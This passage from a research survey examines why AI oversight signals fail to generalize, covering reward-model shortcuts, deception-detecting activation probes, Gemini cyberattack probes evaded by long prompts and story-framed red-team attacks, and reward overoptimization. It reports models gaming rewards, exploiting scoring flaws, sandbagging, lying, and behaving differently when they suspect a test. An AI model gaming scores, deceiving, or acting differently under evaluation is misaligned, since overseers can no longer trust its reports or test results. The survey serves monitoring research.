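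*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, from 2026, identifies another problem with equalizing performance. It presents the same underlying request in several formats. Some, such as multiple-choice questions, allow a program to check the answer. Others are open-ended, including requests wrapped in a jailbreak, and depend on a language model's unreliable judgment. Let R_a be the average error in the checkable format, called the anchor, and R_o the average error in the open format. A symmetric penalty on the variance gives the objective

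½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

With R_o fixed, the slope of the objective in R_a is ½ + (λ/2)(R_a − R_o). If the open format is worse (R_o > R_a), this slope is negative when λ exceeds 1/(R_o − R_a), so making the anchor worse lowers the objective.

For example, suppose R_a = 0.1, R_o = 0.5 and λ = 5. The objective is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If R_a rises to 0.2 and R_o stays the same, the objective falls to 0.35 + 0.1125 = 0.4625. The objective is lowest at R_a = 0.3, where the policy makes three times as many errors in the reliable format as it did at first and does no better in the open one. The paper proves that such a harmful direction exists in the policy's parameters whenever the open format is worse, λ is large enough, and the two errors do not depend on the parameters in the same way.

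Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR) replaces the penalty with

λ(R_o − c)²

where c equals the current value of R_a but counts as a constant when training computes the slope. The penalty's slope is then 2λ(R_o − R_a) times the slope of R_o, and contains no term that pushes R_a up. If the open format is worse than the anchor, the penalty pushes the policy to improve there. If the open format appears better than the anchor, which may mean that the policy has found a way to fool the judge, the penalty pushes the other way. It would also do so if the policy really were better at open-ended answers.

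The fix applies only to the penalty, so performance on the anchor can still fall for other reasons, since both formats share the same parameters. AIR also needs someone to supply several versions of each request and decide which to trust.

The experiments tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics. The baselines were GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and its variant GSPO. The table gives group accuracy, the percentage of requests for which the model handles every version correctly, averaged over the three subjects. The new versions came from different language models and procedures than the training versions.

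| Training method | Familiar versions | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.7 | 23.1 |
| GRPO with symmetric penalty | 34.4 | 18.3 |
| GRPO with AIR | 69.4 | 56.5 |
| GSPO | 58.6 | 30.2 |
| GSPO with symmetric penalty | 34.3 | 23.2 |
| GSPO with AIR | 77.3 | 54.8 |

The paper's main figures are gains of 12.71 percent in group accuracy and 33.49 percent in consistency on new versions. Both are percentage-point differences in group accuracy between GRPO with AIR and plain GRPO. On new safety prompts, the score rose from 13.7 to 60.8 percent. On familiar mathematics prompts, it fell from 64.6 to 63.7 percent, perhaps because a program can check most mathematics answers in any format.

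The symmetric penalty reduced group accuracy in both settings, with the largest drops on safety and moral reasoning, where the formats differ most in reliability. This pattern fits the derivation, but the main results do not include separate accuracy figures for the anchors, so they do not directly show that the anchors got worse.

Another test replaced the judge of open-ended safety answers with a rule that rewarded any response containing a refusal phrase such as "I am sorry." Both GRPO and GRPO with AIR learned to get nearly the full reward. A stricter judge found that plain GRPO had learned little real safety, while GRPO with AIR had kept much more of it. A reliable signal in one format can therefore compensate for a bad one in another, but the reward for open answers remains just as easy to exploit.

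### Benchmarks that reword the responses

Ordinary benchmarks cannot show whether a reward model depends on superficial wording, because they present each pair of responses in only one form. *reWordBench* (2025) applies edits that preserve the meaning of the responses or at least their ranking, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Leading reward models lost a lot of accuracy even after minor edits, and some fell well below the 50 percent expected by chance. Noise alone would not push accuracy that low, so the edits must have changed something that the models use as evidence of quality.

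Training a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same response roughly halved its loss of accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons. It also made the model more robust to other kinds of edits, which suggests that robustness to one kind of superficial change partly transfers to others.

An average over edits can hide individual failures. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, under which a reward model is unstable on a pair if at least one edit reverses the model's preference while keeping the content and the human preference. A policy that searches for high scores could find such an edit even if most edits are harmless. One reversal proves that a model is unstable, but no finite set of edits can prove that it is stable.

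### Which reward features held up

The best evidence on how reward models respond to a legitimate feature comes from tests on the final answers to mathematics problems. The CausalRM team took correct solutions from seven datasets and made only the final answer wrong. The reward fell in 86.1 percent of cases with CausalRM and in 65.0 percent with the ordinary reward model. Replacing a wrong answer with the correct one gave similar figures. CausalRM therefore responds to correctness more reliably than the ordinary model. Its scores also vary less with length. Still, its score did not fall in about one in seven cases where a correct answer was made wrong.

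The table lists what a developer must specify for each method and the changes under which researchers tested it.

| Method | What the developer must name | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|
| Independence penalty | the spurious attribute and its value for each response | a phrase, concept or length no longer linked to quality |
| CROME | legitimate attributes, which a language model can list | new benchmarks; rewording and irrelevant additions |
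| CausalRM | nothing | new datasets; a phrase that no longer predicts preferences |
| Group invariant learning | nothing; the method infers groups | new sources of prompts |
| AIR | versions of each request, and which of them to trust | new wordings and jailbreak formats |

When researchers plant a stock phrase that then stops predicting preferences, several methods can remove most of its influence on a reward model. Reward models have also become more robust to rewording, but it still partly affects them. There is no general answer for how to treat length, because its relation to quality differs between mathematics and dialogue and from prompt to prompt.

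Removing spurious features from a reward model cannot make it predict the preferences of raters who judge by different standards. SHP, one of the new dialogue datasets in the CausalRM experiments, takes its preferences from Reddit votes. All four reward models tested on it scored between 50.4 and 54.2 percent, close to chance, and CausalRM did no better than ordinary training. The theory of causal direction would predict this result if Reddit voters use different standards from the annotators in the training data.

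Selecting strongly for high scores also tests a reward model more severely than a fixed test set does. Srivastava and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of N responses to harmful prompts. The chosen responses became less safe as N increased from 2 to 32, though less so with CROME than with the ordinary model. The attack success rate rose from 32.2 to 39.4 percent with CROME and from 32.8 to 42.1 percent with the ordinary model.

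## Transfer tests of probes that read model activations

Researchers can easily study shortcuts in reward models by planting phrases, but this is harder with probes because nobody knows in advance how a shortcut appears among thousands of activation values. So most probe studies use a transfer test, in which researchers fit a probe on one dataset and score it on another that differs in topic, format or type of lie.

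### Fitting a probe and scoring it elsewhere

Let x be a response's activations at one layer, averaged over its tokens, and let y be 1 if the response is deceptive and 0 if it is honest. A linear probe has a weight vector w and a constant b. Training chooses them to minimize

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖², where p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The sum is small when the probe gives high probabilities to the correct labels, and the last term penalizes large weights. The penalty matters because a probe often has more weights than training examples. Yoo and Skapars had 231 usable role-play responses, each with 4,096 activation values, so many different weight vectors could fit the training labels perfectly but give different predictions on new data.

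In a transfer test, w and b stay fixed while the probe scores a new dataset. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the probe ranks lies above honest answers about as often as chance would, and one well below 0.5 means that it tends to rank honest answers above lies. Even a probe with a high AUROC can miss lies when its threshold is set to flag few ordinary answers. In an extreme case from *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), a probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.936 on a dataset with 139 lies, but caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary answers.

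A probe may transfer poorly because the activations on the new dataset lack the information it was trained to detect, or because they contain that information in a direction the probe did not learn. Training a second probe on the new dataset can distinguish these two cases.

### A better direction in the same activations

Yoo and Skapars tested their role-play probe, which reads a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, on three other datasets. In Insider Trading Confirm, a model acting as a trader has hidden its use of inside information, and someone asks it to confirm that it used none. In Insider Trading Report, the trader decides whether to admit in a report that it used inside information. In Sandbagging, the prompt tells the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging.

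Yoo and Skapars took the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, which are the uncorrelated directions along which those activations vary most. Probes that used only these components but were trained on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the components did contain the information needed to classify the new datasets.

They then looked for a subset of the components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer. Their greedy search starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on the new dataset, stopping when the improvement falls below 0.001. The probe's weights always come from role-play data, and the new dataset's labels affect only the choice of components. The search selected an average of 8 components for Confirm, 14 for Sandbagging and 15 for Report. AUROC on held-out examples rose to 0.929 on Report and 0.832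 on Sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those datasets.

Yoo and Skapars call this an upper bound on transfer rather than an estimate of performance on unfamiliar data, because the search needs labeled examples from the new dataset. It isn't strictly an upper bound, since a greedy search can miss the best subset. A developer with labels from the new dataset could do slightly better by training on them directly. The experiment shows that role-play data contain a direction that transfers, but a developer without labels from deployment would need another way to find it.

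Two simple rules for choosing which components to keep did not reliably improve transfer. Keeping the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave about the same transfer as using all the activations. The search chose one of that probe's 15 highest-weighted components for Report, one for Sandbagging and none for Confirm. Keeping the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on the new dataset worked well on Report but fell below chance on Sandbagging. A likely reason is that a component can separate lies from honest answers in both datasets but in opposite directions, so weights learned on role-play would push the score the wrong way.

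A third rule used no data from the new datasets. For each component, a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components rated 6, the highest rating given, in both runs. One of these contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, while a component that contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status got a 3. The resulting probe scored 0.881 on Report and 0.662 on Sandbagging, closing 78 percent and 25 percent of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search. Confirm had too little room for improvement to be informative.

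The language model supplies prior knowledge about which contrasts are likely to be stable, which a single environment cannot provide. Its judgment is imperfect, since the search had chosen the medical-leave component for two of the three datasets. A detector that scores 0.662 is still poor, and all these results come from one small model and one training dataset.

### Instruction style, trigger words and compliance

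Probes for harmful requests give a more direct example of a shortcut. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's activations to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on new collections of harmful prompts. For a probe of Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 99.4 percent on held-out prompts to 0.4 percent on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

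That figure makes the failure look worse than it was. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on it is the detection rate at one fixed threshold, and a uniform drop in scores could lower that rate even if the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. Wang and colleagues' other experiments are better evidence of a shortcut. They had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless prompts. Paraphrasing the same prompts to remove their typical phrasing brought accuracy back to between 83 and 100 percent. On harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, false alarm rates were 40 to 80 percent.

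The language models classified at least 96 percent of the prompts correctly when asked directly, so they could recognize harm, but the probes had learned to detect something easier. A simple statistical classifier using only word counts exceeded 95 percent accuracy on most of the training datasets, so the probes could fit most of that data well without learning anything else.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for shortcuts in lie detectors by reversing one correlation at a time. They collected answers from models playing 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, along with the models' ordinary correct answers. In this collection the prompt alone gives the label away. They therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt.

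Three further tests set truth against a feature that often accompanies it:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer the more probable one.
- In the belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief.
- In the compliance test, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. The prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices are 13 in round brackets and 11 in square ones.

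The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five existing probes, labeled by their training data, and for a new one.

| Training data | Answers with their own prompts | Both answers after one character prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
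| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| True and false statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All five existing probes rank untruthful answers above truthful ones in the compliance test. Their training data contained few or no cases where the truthful answer goes against the prompt, so they could have learned to use compliance as a sign of truth.

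The new probe's training data come in three equal parts. In two of them, the model is supposed to state facts, so a true statement also obeys the request. In the third, the prompt asks for a wrong answer, so a true statement disobeys it. A probe that relied only on obedience would be right in two thirds of the training examples, whereas one that tracks truth can be right in all of them. Ordinary training therefore favors a probe that tracks truth, and von Klinski and colleagues needed no invariance penalty.

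The perfect scores on the three reversal tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data around the same features. The results with character prompts are more informative, since no such characters appeared in training. They also replicated on two Gemma models, where this probe never scored below 0.90. But on one of those models, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three reversal tests and only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt, so it must rely on some shortcut that nobody has identified.

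### Three subjects and one template

A probe that relies on a shortcut can also pass a transfer test if the datasets share that shortcut. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B for true and false answers to 12 questions each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.0 on each of the others. However, every false answer was prompted with the same role-play template, which introduces a fiction game, and every true answer with a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, the probe may have learned to recognize the template.

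Neither ICP nor IRM would help here, because the template accompanies every lie and no honest answer in all three subjects. Its relation to the label is therefore invariant across them, and adding more school subjects would not change that.

Nyoma then varied the template with a bluffing game, in which the model has to make a user believe something false. To compare models of different sizes, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 fixed prompts. The average AUROC was 0.87 when a probe moved to another template within the same model family, and 0.82 when both the template and the model family changed. These are good results, but both templates tell the model to deceive, so the probes could still be using that instruction as a shortcut.

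Prompt length could also explain the transfer, because the prompts for lies are longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length with meaningless filler. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, so the experiment doesn't show whether length produced the earlier result.

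### One general detector or several

Because of these failures, researchers disagree about whether a general deception detector is feasible. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that developers should build separate probes for specific kinds of deception. They train each probe on pairs of prompts that contain the same factual statement, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement.

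One study trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7 percent for the choice of layer and 2.5 percent for the set of factual statements. In this design, changing "deceive" to "conceal" or "exaggerate" can therefore affect performance much more than collecting more facts.

Across ten test datasets, a probe with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from a set designed around specific kinds of deception, gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the standard instructions.

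The larger gain has the same weakness as the greedy search of Yoo and Skapars. Natarajan and colleagues picked each winner by its score on the test data, so some of the gain is luck. If 16 equally good probes each had an independent measurement error of 0.02, the highest-scoring one would on average appear 0.035 better than it is. Natarajan and colleagues therefore chose a probe on one half of each dataset and ranked it on the other half. The chosen probe came first in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance, so the differences between probes are largely real. Choosing a probe this way still requires labels from the dataset it will be used on.

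They also generated test data for 16 known kinds of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one for 12 kinds but ranked in the top three for only 8. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, but not reliably.

The largest gain was on questions from the MASK benchmark, where models are pressured to lie about facts they otherwise state correctly. AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, but reversing the sign of the original probe would already have raised it to 0.626, so most of the improvement comes from correcting a reversal. In one example, the prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, and the standard probe flags a truthful answer. This looks like the compliance shortcut that von Klinski and colleagues describe. Better training data for a general probe might have corrected the reversal as well as a specialized probe did.

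Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for a few activation directions shared by many kinds of deception. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and took the first three principal components of those averages. For most pairs of datasets, probes that used only these three coordinates transferred better than probes that used all the activations, and the gains were largest where the full-activation probes transferred poorly. Some three-coordinate probes did worse on the dataset they were trained on. When the researchers added sycophantic characters and their opposites, the resulting coordinates also improved transfer between deception and sycophancy.

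Like invariant learning, this approach discards most directions before fitting the probe. But the choice of which directions to keep is based on the theory that a language model's behavior follows from the character it is simulating, rather than on a comparison of labeled environments.

The method did not carry over directly to a larger model. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt it for Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. Probes on the three coordinates had an average AUROC of 0.639 on datasets they had not trained on, compared with 0.732 for probes on all the activations. They also tried a simpler version, which added ten characters, some of whom deny knowing things they know, and used the difference between the average deceptive and honest activations as the probe's direction. This version did better on Llama, scoring 0.916, but scored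 only 0.453 on Qwen 2.5 72B, below the ordinary probes' 0.559.

Even the good result on Llama depends partly on wording. In one dataset, nearly every lie is a denial of knowledge, so checking whether the reply denies knowing the answer gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues isolated the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," some of which were lies and some true. On these, their character-based directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, within the range of random directions.

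They then built a direction for knowledge. They wrote the same denial after questions that the model could answer and after questions that nobody could, and took the difference in average activations. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, both above the random range. It failed on Gemma, though there were only 34 lies to test it on. Using the same reply rules out its wording as a shortcut, but the questions still differ, and a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95 percent of the time.

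### Evidence from training on many datasets

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of true and false statements, including logical, fictional and ethical ones. Probes trained on one kind transferred well to the others and to some existing honesty tests. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. But one probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every kind, about as well as the best individual probes.

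A general direction therefore exists for these datasets, even though training on only one of them does not find it. The joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie that Ying and colleagues tested it on, so the result doesn't predict how well it would do on a new kind. They warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss unfamiliar kinds of deception. This is compatible with Natarajan and colleagues' advice, because a developer may be unable to collect examples of every kind.

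Ying and colleagues also found a quantity that predicts transfer almost perfectly. For a probe w_A from one dataset and a probe w_B trained on the test dataset, it is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This explained 98 percent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary angle between the probes. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, so the whole expression is simply the correlation between those scores. Since w_B separates the test labels almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate with it should do so too. The formula describes transfer well, but a developer cannot use it to forecast transfer to deployment, because computing w_B requires labels from there.

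A fairer test of training on many datasets evaluates the probe on a dataset left out of training. Ying and colleagues report that *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percent accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly across tasks. Al Zami and colleagues found a smaller version of the same effect. Probes trained on five datasets together averaged 0.850 on the sixth, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one. The pooled probes also had more training examples, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

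The source of a probe's training text may also matter. Al Zami and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kirch and colleagues, who found that probes generalize worse when they train on off-policy data, meaning text that the monitored model did not write. If a researcher inserts a lie into a transcript, the model's activations reflect reading the lie and may lack whatever led the model to lie by itself. When Al Zami and colleagues trained on 3,285 of Llama's own answers instead of instruction pairs, the average AUROC on Liars' Bench rose by 0.100, although the two training sets also differ in content. However, von Klinski and colleagues' best probe trained entirely on inserted statements and still scored 0.98 on lies that the models had written. Off-policy data are therefore a risk, but good coverage of the relevant contrasts can apparently make up for it.

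### Probes in production

Google DeepMind tested the probes it built for Gemini under a different shift. The probes detect whether a prompt requests help with a cyberattack, which experts can usually judge from the text. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on conversations, attempts at evasion, and prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code. In red teaming, a language model disguised each attack as part of a story. The table gives error rates in percent, with each classifier's threshold set on separate short prompts.

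| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Red-team attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, long prompts in training | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 scores | 82.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 38.5 |
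| Maximum over short windows | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

The linear probe misses almost all long attacks because averaging across tokens dilutes them. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has nearly the same problem. Taking the highest token score instead solves it, but harmless tokens can still raise that score. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold by chance, a prompt of 900,000 such tokens is flagged about 59 percent of the time. The version with 20 separate maxima flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

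Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise, which computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3 percent of long attacks, with no long prompts in its training. Adding long prompts to an attention probe's training worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The window design makes the score less sensitive to length, much as counterfactual invariance would require. The researchers could build this in because they knew that length was the problem.

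Kramár and colleagues had no similar fix for multi-turn attacks or for red teaming. The chosen probe missed 26 percent of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. They conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable design and varied training data. They also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies only the prompts for which the probe's score is neither high nor low. Sending Gemini about 8 percent of prompts gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error overlap.

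### How well invariance explains the results

There appears to be no published test of ICP or IRM on probes for deception or harmful requests. Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that researchers designed IRM and related methods mainly to classify images and tabular data, and had not adapted any of them to generate text. The nearest experiment is the toxicity study by Adragna and colleagues, who used IRM to fit a linear classifier to a language model's vectors. The invariance account therefore has only indirect support for probes.

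The strongest support for the theory comes from reversals. A probe that had learned nothing useful would score about 0.5 on new data. The probes in the compliance test scored 0.03 to 0.39, which means they had learned a real relation that the researchers then reversed. Adding training examples in which truth and compliance differ removed the problem, as the theory would predict. Yoo and Skapars's results also fit the theory, since the role-play data contained a direction that transferred, but ordinary training tended to select other directions.

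The Gemini probes' failure on long prompts does not require that explanation, because only the inputs changed. Ahuja and colleagues found no clear advantage for IRM under that kind of shift. Gains from pooling many datasets are consistent with both explanations, because more datasets break up spurious correlations and also cover more of the input space.

Some probes may fail to transfer because researchers define deception differently. Ying and colleagues include a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, and they count true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. von Klinski and colleagues label answers by whether they contradict what the model normally says, whatever the prompt demands. A probe that tracks factual truth perfectly would pass the second test but rank the statements in the first dataset in reverse. No method can find a signal that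 has the same relation to "deception" under both definitions.

A direct experiment would use several deception datasets with the same definition of deception and the same proportion of lies, holding out each dataset in turn. It would compare probes trained on the same examples from the remaining datasets using ordinary training, IRM, and the conditional penalty of Veitch and colleagues. If shortcuts that vary between datasets are the main problem, the penalties should lower AUROC on the training datasets and raise it on the held-out one. If coverage is the problem, adding training datasets should improve held-out AUROC more than the penalties, which should have no benefit.

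The number of datasets could limit such an experiment. Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations they studied vary mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 directions. With 100 directions, Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem would require 200 environments for a linear probe, while Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition would require no more than about 100. But Liars' Bench has seven datasets and Natarajan and colleagues used ten, so a null result could mean either that invariance had failed or that there were too few environments.

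## Evidence on shifts caused by training, by the monitored model and by oversight itself

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the environments before fitting a signal, and the signal did not influence the environments. In real oversight, a developer may train a policy to raise the signal, the monitored model may detect that it is being tested, and an alarm may lead people to prevent the outcome it predicted. Each of these violates a different assumption about environments.

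### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects know the decision rule and adapt to it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in order to pass the screen also become more skilled. If skill leads people to contribute but not the reverse, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without making them better engineers.

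In the formal model, a person with features x makes the change a that maximizes f(x + a) − c(a; x), where f is the classifier's score and c is the cost of the change. Improvement is the average of the target Y after everyone has adapted, minus its average before. Miller and colleagues say that the classifier encourages improvement if this difference is positive and gaming otherwise.

Only a change to a cause of Y can alter Y, so designing good incentives requires some causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues prove a formal version of this claim. They consider a procedure that takes any data distribution, target and cost function, and either returns a classifier that encourages improvement or correctly reports that none exists. They show that someone who knows which variables are directly linked, but not which of each pair is the cause, could use this procedure to find the direction of every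 link.

The proposed test of a link between A and B makes B the target and sets the cost function so that people can change only A. The procedure returns a classifier if A causes B and reports failure if B causes A, because changing A then cannot affect B. The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in some way that raises the average value of its effect. It does not require people to respond perfectly to the classifier, which matters for trained policies because their responses are only approximately optimal.

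Observational data alone generally cannot determine these directions, so such a procedure would need causal information from elsewhere. Miller and colleagues point out that this does not rule out good incentives, since experiments can provide that information. A developer also needs only a good reward for one task, not a general procedure, and could find one by luck, but would then have to measure Y after training to know that the reward had worked.

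### A feature that fails once it is rewarded

Suppose X is how thoroughly a coding agent tests its code, Y is the quality of the code, and Z is how favorably the agent's report describes it:

X ← noise with variance v
Y ← X + noise with variance 1
Z ← Y + noise with variance 1

The variance v differs between environments, but the distribution of Z given Y is the same in all of them. Z therefore passes the check that suits an anticausal signal.

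The developer now trains the agent to maximize Z. Training can change X by a and Z by b, with a penalty of ½(pa² + 2qab + rb²), where pr − q² = 1. The penalty represents whatever makes a change hard to reach, such as a training term that discourages drift from the original model. In this setup, which follows an example by Miller and colleagues, the best response is a = −q and b = p, and Y changes by the same amount as X.

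| Relation between testing and reporting | p, q, r | Change in quality | Change in score | Score minus quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Thorough testing makes a favorable report easier | 1.25, −0.5, 1 | +0.5 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| Testing takes effort away from the report | 1.25, 0.5, 1 | −0.5 | +1.25 | +1.75 |

In every row, a given report score now corresponds to worse code than before. The second row also shows that rewarding an effect of Y can improve Y, even though the score becomes a misleading measurement. The rule that rewards should avoid non-causal features therefore has exceptions.

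If the developer rewards X instead and the costs are separate, X and Y both rise by 1, and the relation between them stays the same. But a developer rarely observes the cause itself. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that people often change an observed feature through unobserved ones, only some of which affect the target. For example, an agent can raise the number of tests it writes by adding useful tests or trivial ones. Whether the count is "causal" depends on which kind it added.

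Early work on strategic classification assumed that the true outcome stays fixed when people change their features. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops this assumption, so its learning algorithm has to account both for how people change their features in response to the classifier and for how those changes affect the outcomes.

An invariance test checks whether a relation holds across environments, assuming that those environments arise independently of the signal. That assumption fails here because training favors any change that raises the score, including changes that break the relation.

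### How reward models lose validity

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, and optimized responses against each proxy. Both scores rose at first, but with enough optimization the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

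Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized and original policies, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved. The change in the gold score approximately followed

d(α − βd) when choosing the best of n responses
d(α − β log d) with reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxy models allowed higher gold scores. A penalty on drift had much the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance. Since the gold model is itself a neural network, the curves do not tell a developer where human ratings would peak.

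Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning damage a signal differently. Selection only picks among the original model's responses, so for any one prompt, a chosen response with a score of 5 is as good on average as any other response with that score. If quality falls as n grows, the highest-scoring responses must be worse than those with somewhat lower scores. A developer can check for this in advance by having people rate many high-scoring responses from the original model. Reinforcement learning can also produce new kinds of responses, whose quality at a given score may differ, and the developer cannot detect this from ratings of the original model's responses.

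The same problem appeared in two of the newer experiments described earlier, the 2025 best-of-N tests of CROME and the 2026 test that rewarded refusal phrases. Neither traced a full curve, so they do not show whether Gao and colleagues' formulas still hold for current models.

A model can also exploit a score during a single task, without further training. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with known scoring flaws and raised the target to make it hard to reach honestly. The model exploited the flaws. This was one task in a forum post that its author calls very tentative, but it suggests that keeping a signal out of training does not fully protect it if the model can work out how the score is calculated.

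### Models that recognize tests

ICP assumes that a change of environment does not directly affect the target. This assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, because the test setting itself then influences whether the model misbehaves.

Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 7 percent of tasks when it believes it is in a test and in 34 percent when it doesn't. If it believes this in 96 percent of test runs but only 10 percent of real tasks, the rate is about 8 percent in testing and about 31 percent in use. Ten test suites could all give 8 percent, and evaluators could not infer the higher rate from that agreement.

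The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in 96 percent of runs in one AISI test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure measures how often the question came up in the model's reasoning, not how often the model concluded that it was in a test or whether its behavior changed as a result. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

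Anthropic used a different measure for Mythos 5.2 in its November system card, a report on the model's safety, which cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the investigator connected these signs to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

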